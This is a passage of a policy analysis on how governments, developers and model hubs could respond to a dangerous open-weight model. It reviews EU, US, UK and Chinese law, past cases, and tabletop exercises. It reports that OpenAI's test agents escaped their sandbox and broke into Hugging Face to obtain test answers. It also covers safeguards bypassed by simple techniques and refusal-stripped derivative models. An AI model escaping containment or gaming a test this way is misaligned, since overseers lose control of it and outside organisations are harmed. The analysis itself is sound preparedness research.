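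The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they are in this group. A provider of such a model based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission would have a contact even if Marlin were Chinese. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be harder.

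The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the finished products that people build on models. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, which Marlin's developer could do for its own files in an afternoon. Recall means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A carmaker can recall a car because the owner brings it in, but Marlin's developer can't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

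A recall would most plausibly require the developer to do whatever it still can. That might include deleting its own copies from every hub, writing to everyone on a gated download list, asking hosts to stop serving the model, and offering a safer one. European users with lawyers would probably comply with a recall notice. It would be strange to fine a developer for failing to retrieve copies that other people have downloaded, and the Commission should say in advance what it would accept as compliance.

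Article 93 is also of little use against modified models released anonymously. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals requires far less. European authorities can order hosting sites to remove illegal content, but a dangerous model may not be illegal.

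### Duties to report after harm has happened

The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to health or property, and severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

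On day 90, Marlin has caused none of these. The developer has learned something alarming about its model, but this provision does not require it to tell anyone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar weakness. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, but a novice's good score on a laboratory exercise is neither of these. Marlin's mid-sized developer also may not have trained a model large enough for the law to cover.

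The law's one provision about preparation requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They could comply by describing their hosted service, since the law does not require separate arrangements for published weights. The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, so the university group could write to it directly, although the danger it would report falls outside the law's definition.

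New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The difference from California can matter for a new model. Suppose somebody causes a disaster with a model on the day of its release and the developer finds out immediately. On the download schedule used earlier, where each week brings half of the remaining downloads, 26% have happened by New York's deadline and 77% by California's. (A developer that waits for a reporting deadline before taking its files down has bigger problems than the deadline.)

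When a model's weights are open, someone other than the developer may be the first to learn of an incident. For example, police investigating a fraud or a poisoning may find the model on a suspect's laptop. None of these laws requires the police to tell the developer, or requires a hub to report what it finds in its own files.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI law with a power like the one in Article 93, and UK AISI can't order anyone to remove a model. In an extreme case, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, so ministers wouldn't have to wait for an attack. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law was inadequate, and the regulations would lapse after 30 days. The regulations could bind a British cloud company, but Britain would mostly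 have to ask Hugging Face to remove files from its site.

China probably has the most practical power over the models that matter most. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and the agency can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

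Webster infers from the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not consider their risks unacceptable. Beijing may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give it time to block a Chinese release. A demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen might change Beijing's attitude, but it could still demand safer training rather than ban open weights.

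On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed more specific controls, covering exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simplified licence. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

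China has thus not restricted hosted access, which the US letter did in June. Neither country tries to control weights that are already public. The simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to stop a release, and the commerce ministry has named preventing misuse as one of its aims. If Marlin were a Chinese model, that chance would have passed three months before day 90. Beijing could still tell the developer to delete its files and warn its users, and the developer would presumably obey. An American official who wanted this would have to persuade Beijing to make the request.

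### Three versions of Marlin

| Who made the dangerous model | Who could order removal | Who must report | Who must coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer | No US office has a clear power once the weights are public; the European Commission can request withdrawal or recall | The developer, after serious harm, if the model is large enough for EU or state law | No designated US office |
| A Chinese developer, with the weights on a US-owned hub | Beijing, through the developer; the Commerce Department, possibly, through the hub; the European Commission, through the developer | The developer, after serious harm, under EU law; the hub has no such duty | Nobody across the two countries |
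| An anonymous uploader of a derivative | Nobody can compel an uploader they can't find; the hub may remove the file under its own rules | Usually nobody | Nobody |

More authorities could order a response in the Chinese version than in the American one. American law gives officials more power over foreign technology than over domestic technology, and the Chinese government has influence over its companies that the US government lacks over its own. But the extra powers are split among officials in three capitals, who might disagree about whether the danger is real.

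Criminal law helps a little with the derivative. The June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can use those laws once somebody has broken in, but an uploader who has only removed a model's refusals may have done nothing unlawful.

The last column, on coordination, is the emptiest, though coordination is an established legal task in other emergencies. In 2016, for example, President Obama signed a directive that divided the federal response to major cyber incidents, with the FBI leading the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security leading the help for victims. That directive would be useful after someone had used Marlin to attack a network, but it doesn't make any office responsible for acting on a test score. Britain would have a lead department, and the AI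 Office could convene developers that serve the European market, but neither can direct a response in the United States or China.

This gap should be much easier to close than the gap in removal powers. Congress would have to define dangerous weights, and courts would have to decide whether those weights are speech, before anyone had firm authority to order Marlin off an American hub. A coordinator doesn't need that authority to call the hub, share the test result with UK AISI and warn DNA suppliers. On day 90, any of half a dozen American offices could lawfully do all three, but none is required to.

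## What was done when released models raised alarm

No public case matches Marlin exactly, because nobody has announced that a trial with human participants found serious uplift in a model whose weights had already been released. But developers, hubs and officials have been dealing with alarming open-weight models since at least 2022. What they did and how long they took are probably a better guide to the next response than their written policies.

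### GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, trained an open-weight language model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. Kilcher then deployed bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, on the same board, where they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. In early June Kilcher posted a video about the experiment and uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face.

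Kilcher had announced the model, so nobody had to detect it. Researchers objected, and Hugging Face's staff debated what to do. Hugging Face at first disabled only the tool for trying the model in a browser. Within days it also blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained elsewhere.

The hub had full control over GPT-4chan's page and acted quickly, but it seems to have worked out its standard for such a model as it went along. Its action had a modest effect, and the danger was also modest. The model made abuse easier to produce, though nobody showed that it could help anyone cause large-scale harm.

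The response to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, took far longer. The company Runway published the weights in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power for the project, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its property, and then withdrew the request. So even when the model came out, Hugging Face couldn't be sure which company had the right to decide on its release.

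On December 20, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images, contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on part of the list. LAION, the German non-profit that maintained it, took the list offline almost immediately and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

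Cleaning the list did not change the model, which had finished training long before. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safeguards. Runway removed the original from Hugging Face in late August 2024, more than eight months later, and did not publicly link the removal to Thiel's finding. Other users' copies stayed on Hugging Face.

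The model was nearly two years old by then and still among the most downloaded image models. A late takedown may therefore sometimes prevent more downloads than the simple schedule used earlier suggests. This one probably prevented few, since anyone who wanted the model could find a copy on the same site.

LAION could act in a day because it controlled the list and had only one decision to make. Nobody was in that position with the model. Thiel could only make recommendations, Runway had no deadline, and Hugging Face left the decision to Runway.

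Thiel's finding concerned the model's training data and was not a test of uplift, but the harm was already known. Two months earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, had reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images on a single forum. A plan that only a laboratory test could trigger would have missed this case, so evidence that people are already using a model to do harm should also be a trigger.

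### Kimi K3 and the debate over a ban

Kimi K3 raised alarm before anybody outside Moonshot had its weights. The company launched the hosted version on July 16, 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights on July 27.

The assessment relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it completes, from reproducing a crash to taking full control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

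UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if given initial access.

These results were reassuring about Kimi K3's rank, but less so about how much it would help an attacker. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the 76.2% describes versions the public can't use. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone choosing among downloadable models, the relevant comparison was with GLM-5.2, which Kimi K3 outperformed on both tests. The institutes did not test how much Kimi K3 helped people, so the results do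 not establish that it provided serious uplift.

The testers acknowledged the limits of their quick test. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted what they could run, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public, when Moonshot could no longer reverse the release.

In the United States, people mostly argued about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes heated arguments in Silicon Valley after Moonshot released the model's weights, and growing concern in Washington about China's progress. The White House had accused Moonshot that month of using banned Nvidia chips. That accusation was about how Moonshot built the model, and the government would need different evidence to show that the model was dangerous.

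No ban came in time to affect Kimi K3 or its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the successor's weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so a Chinese company could still release its best model through an American hub.

Moonshot had planned the staged release, and the institutes used the interval well. But if Kimi K3 had scored 76% on July 23, Moonshot would have had four days to decide whether to go ahead, and neither institute could have ordered it to wait. The institutes had not announced a score at which they would ask for a delay, and Moonshot had not announced one at which it would agree.

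### GLM-5.3, from the developer's warning to outside tests

Z.ai, the company that made GLM-5.3, was the first to warn about it. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so the ability can't have surprised the company.

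The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though only the effects of the training are included in the released weights. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source software developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies and their chosen customers.

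The weights came out after the two weeks, under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. On August 17, while Z.ai still held the only copies, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly warned about open-weight models with this level of hacking skill. But Z.ai alone decided when to release the weights. It had fixed the length of the delay at the start, and it is unclear what test result would have led it to wait longer.

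CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the release, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On September 29, Anthropic published a study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

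The same study found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview. That closed model had alarmed Anthropic enough in April that the company restricted access to it. If both models had the same number of attempts, a gap that small could easily be chance.

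A success rate of 12% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time:

1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72

The true figure is probably lower, because a model may succeed repeatedly on an easy flaw and never on a hard one, in which case extra attempts help much less. Browser makers also already knew about these flaws, so the exploits would mainly threaten people who had not installed the update.

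Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it benefits if customers and officials distrust open ones. But testers without that interest have reported similar findings. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading closed models were still ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On October 30 Japan's AI safety institute reported from its own evaluation that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

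Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. That is close to a finding of serious uplift, but they based it on tests of the model and did not compare attackers with and without it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

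Lambert's observation is some evidence, since a tool that made large attacks easy for everyone should have left some trace. But a month is a short time, and it's hard for outsiders to tell which model an attacker used. CISA's alert of November 30 described numerous incidents involving AI agents but gave little information about which models were involved. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore better evidence against an immediate disaster than against a gradual rise in ordinary break-ins.

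The most useful preparation for GLM-5.3 was Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview when it restricted the model in April. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability eventually, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, came close in under five months. The lag between closed and open models gave defenders this head start. How much it helped depends on how many of the flaws software makers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before Z.ai released the weights.

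### One derivative removed, others left up

In early October Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for attacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the publication Transformer, found similar models still on the site in November, including some derived from GLM-5.3 and some from the same uploader.

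The hub had written grounds for the removal because its content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But a model that has only had its refusals removed may not be "designed" for any particular purpose. In July the hub held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many of their users just want a model that doesn't lecture them, and one maker of refusal-removal software told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine".

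That can explain why Hugging Face has not deleted all 6,500, but not why one model advertised for attacks came down while others with similar descriptions stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about this, so nobody outside the company can tell who noticed the model, how long the decision took, or whether staff applied a rule that the remaining models satisfied or just acted on one complaint.

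The removal probably had almost no effect on attackers, who could pick another derivative from the same site. Hosting still matters, though. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made the fair point to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this differs from giving everyone finished models. To reduce this harm, a hub would have to search for all the derivatives at once and keep searching, because uploaders can work quickly. About a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Stokel-Walker found a version on Hugging Face advertised as unrestricted.

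Because of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, anyone who keeps a list of emergency contacts at the hub should check whether those people still have the authority to take a model down.

### What Moonshot's data cuts achieved

Moonshot tried to deal with the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test on exploiting real software flaws:

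| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for training a comparison version and publishing a result that suggests its own measure had a limited effect. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls this part of the announcement unusually frank for a model launch, but notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out.

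The best argument for Moonshot's decision is probably that DeepSeek's slightly stronger model was already public, so by this test Moonshot's model added little to what attackers could get. DeepSeek's release tiers rely on the same reasoning and have the same weakness, because by then both companies' models were far better at this than anything available in July.

On December 8, UK AISI published the test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5. One of the simulated networks represented a small company that followed basic security guidance, with antivirus software running on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke all the way through it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is too few attempts to show that either model is better.

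The testers had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards to get that result. They used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and it refused nothing. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 on each complete break-in to that network.

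This is stronger evidence of uplift than the Kimi K3 assessment provided. A person with no hacking skill would have almost no chance of breaking into a network like this alone, and here a model did it for the price of a cheap phone. UK AISI still did not show serious uplift in the full sense, which depends on what other open models would have achieved on the same networks and how closely a simulated company resembles a real one. UK AISI reasonably treated the result as a warning for small organisations without waiting for those answers, and referred businesses to the National Cyber Security Centre's security advice.

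The warning came about five weeks after the weights were released. Official tests in 2026 have mostly come late, as the dates for four models show. The last column assumes that half of the remaining downloads happen each week.

| Model | Weights public | Official assessment | Timing | Downloads already made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | CAISI, July 8 | 22 days after | 89% |
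| Kimi K3 | July 27 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23 | 4 days before | None |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 28 | CAISI, September 17 | About 20 days after | 86% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About November 4 | UK AISI, December 8 | About 34 days after | 97% |

CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on the date shown, and the other dates are publication dates. The institutes may have shared findings privately earlier.

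The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro could have come sooner. UK AISI tested the model through Moonshot's hosted service, which opened on October 23, twelve days before the weights were released. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had taken seven days from the hosted launch. At the same pace, a preliminary result for Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been ready on October 30, five days before the weights were released. The new networks may not have been ready, and a quick test would have given Moonshot less information than the full one, but it could have raised the question while Moonshot still controlled every copy.

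Moonshot might well have released the model anyway. It knew from its own test that the released version solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, and it had promised a release date. Moonshot planned the data cuts before release, when only it could make them, and they worked to some extent. But it had not stated a level of hacking ability above which it would withhold the weights.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

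In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The danger came from closed models, so the breach is not evidence for or against serious uplift from open ones. It is still relevant because a developer and a hub would have to cooperate over Marlin, and in this case OpenAI and Hugging Face had to deal with an emergency neither had expected.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

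*Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to connect small warning signs, flagged the intrusion. The agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend and reached a few internal datasets and service passwords. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, on July 21. That is a short time for a company to work out what its own experiment has done, and OpenAI may have contacted Hugging Face before then. Arnold and Llerena list how quickly OpenAI detected the breach and alerted those affected among the open questions.

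When OpenAI knew the cause and when it told Hugging Face matter more than the gap between the two public statements. If OpenAI knew on the first day and called Hugging Face within the hour, the coordination worked and only the public disclosure was slow. If Hugging Face learned the cause shortly before everyone else, its staff spent most of a week hunting for an attacker who could have been identified with one phone call.

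With Marlin, there might be no such call. OpenAI could eventually identify the attacker because it ran the agents and had records of what they did. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, the hub could have contained the attack just as well but might never have learned which model to investigate.

The law may not have required OpenAI to report anything. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. That category covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

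The agents had certainly bypassed OpenAI's controls. Whether they deceived anyone is arguable, since they may just have used every available means of solving the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, but nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and fell far short of mass casualties.

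Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge these conditions without the information a report would contain. They would require reports of events that reveal something unexpected or expose a safety failure, even if nobody has been harmed. This rule would also cover Marlin on day 90. They accept that most of these reports could come later than reports of severe incidents, so that staff can deal with the problem first. But for a newly published model, that could be too late for a useful takedown.

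Hugging Face also had to improvise its investigation. It began sorting through more than 17,000 recorded actions by sending them to leading hosted models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (CBS News, 2026) quotes chief executive Clément Delangue calling the incident "very weird and unprecedented", which may be why nobody had arranged an exception with those providers beforehand.

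The investigators switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen passwords and attack data stayed on those servers because no outside company had to process them. Hugging Face later paid for computing power so that others could use GLM-5.2 for free.

*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a Chinese open-weight model had helped an American-owned hub while Washington was considering a ban on such models. The case shows that removing open models in an emergency can also take them away from defenders, though one success doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers. If Hugging Face had deleted GLM-5.2 the month before in response to a warning, its own investigators might have had to look for a copy hosted elsewhere.

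A response plan could allow for this by keeping access open for known security teams, much as a host might keep a few safety-critical customers connected during a shutdown. Providers of hosted models could similarly decide in advance which investigators may submit real attack code. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, advises companies to set up an open model on their own machines before they need one. Hugging Face had the servers and staff to do this during an attack, but a hospital would have to choose, install and test the model beforehand.

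## Exercises and studies of planning against improvisation

Hugging Face's investigators improvised well in July, but one incident can't show whether a hub with a playbook would have done better. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing teams that have a playbook for a dangerous open-weight model with teams that don't. But there are exercises on related AI emergencies and several decades of research on other kinds of disaster.

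### Exercises in which the AI system is the victim

On June 13, 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an invented emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies took part in the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* also lists a second exercise and mentions international partners.

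CISA used the exercises to write its AI playbook of January 2025. It kept the simulated incident secret, which Axios describes as standard practice, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook correct failures observed during the exercises.

The exercise was also narrow in scope. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024), it covered incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize" an AI system or a related one. The word "imminently" would let participants act before any damage, but the danger had to be to the systems themselves, as in the playbook that followed.

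French organisers made a similar choice for a crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit on February 11, 2025. Their briefing, *AI & CYBER* (2025), describes attackers who target an invented airport and its AI supplier, poison the data that trains a model, and later trigger a hidden backdoor. Open-source components appear in the scenario as part of what the attackers exploit. Both exercises probably gave participants useful contacts, but neither required them to decide what to do about a model that works as intended and helps a malicious user.

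### Exercises with a dangerous model in circulation

The closest public rehearsal for Marlin took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that the research organisation RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks.

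The exercise had two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed. Acting against the developer was politically difficult, but ministers could pressure it. In the second, a competitor's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, which removed that leverage.

Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They did not know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They depended on the developer for information about the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

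One of these problems gets easier when the weights are public, because a government can then test the model without the developer's cooperation, though it still needs people who can do the testing. The other problems don't depend on who holds the weights, and governments could work on all of them before an emergency.

These exercises are still fairly weak evidence that planning works. No group played the same scenario with a plan. A cabinet that had agreed on a threshold beforehand might have spent the same hour arguing about whether the attacks met it. The officials also had a full turn of practice on a similar crisis before they dealt with the open-weight model, and real ministers would not have had that practice. When a simulated cabinet decides to contact a model hub, the exercise does not test whether the hub would respond on a weekend.

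Shamir and colleagues report priorities for preparation, including agreed thresholds, but their findings don't show whether the three governments have changed anything. In an earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied AI systems that escape human oversight and also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They advised developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. It is mildly reassuring that an analysis and a set of exercises reached the same conclusion about different dangers, though van Soest and Zakaria worked on both.

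RAND has also run exercises in the United States that simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. Its scenario is closer to what the university group feared from Marlin: the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

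The participants' advice depended heavily on a few judgements. One was whether AI had changed biological threats fundamentally or only made existing ones worse. Another was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the particular people who might misuse them. Once a model has been downloaded, the choice is largely limited to concentrating on people, because restrictions reach so few of the copies.

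The participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would be useful whichever model an attacker had used, or if the attacker had used none, so they are a safer investment than a measure aimed at one model. But the exercise begins with a virus already spreading, so it can't show how officials would handle day 90, when they would have only a worrying test result and no patients.

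### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it might have happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, does this for a terrorist attack that uses AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

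Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the thresholds in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI. They are sensible for checking a prediction, but a response plan would need to start much earlier.

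Casper expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction is plausible but rules out little, mainly an attack with a well-protected closed model. A government also can't use it to decide which of the two to prepare for.

There is reason to prepare for attacks that involve hosted models as well as downloaded ones. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) notes that US government investigators got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all of which are hosted. Former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram also told Juelich that the group had begun using AI years ago. So police who find that an attacker used AI shouldn't assume the model was downloaded. If it was hosted, the company may have logs and can still block the attacker's accomplices from using it.

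The pre-mortem is also meant to speed up an informed discussion after an attack so that people can prevent the next one. That seems worthwhile even if all nine predictions fail, because a legislature will probably turn to existing proposals in the week after a disaster.

Any scenario exercise is limited by what its writers can imagine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts haven't anticipated many of the large-scale harms that advanced AI might cause, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Governments had the same problem in other emergencies long before AI.

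### New York's emergency centre after September 11

New York City opened an emergency operations centre in 1999, on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated it on the morning of September 11, 2001, and the building collapsed that afternoon. The city's plan for managing a disaster depended on the centre, and the 9/11 Commission later noted that the city had no backup site.

About three days later the city had a large working replacement at Pier 92, a ship terminal on the Hudson. *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), by James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, examines how the city did this. Researchers from the centre arrived within days of the attack and spent long periods watching the responders.

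Kendra and Wachtendorf concluded that the emergency organisation had survived the loss of its building. Its staff knew their jobs and one another, and they remembered enough about how the old centre had worked to recreate much of it. Preparation for a different disaster also helped. The city had planned to use Pier 92 on September 12 to practise handing out medicine after a biological attack, so officials already had a suitable space in mind.

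The same researchers later studied the boats that carried hundreds of thousands of people out of Lower Manhattan that day. No plan existed for a water evacuation on anything like that scale. Ferry and tugboat crews worked out where to land and whom to take as they went, and the Coast Guard coordinated boats that had begun arriving on their own. The crews could improvise because they knew the harbour and had years of practice handling boats there.

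These studies cover successful responses, and they have no comparison city that had less practice or a better plan. The emergency in New York was also obvious to everyone, and hundreds of organisations began helping before anyone asked. Marlin's situation would be less clear, and on day 90 the developer would first have to persuade people that a test score justified working through the weekend.

### Plans for the wrong emergency

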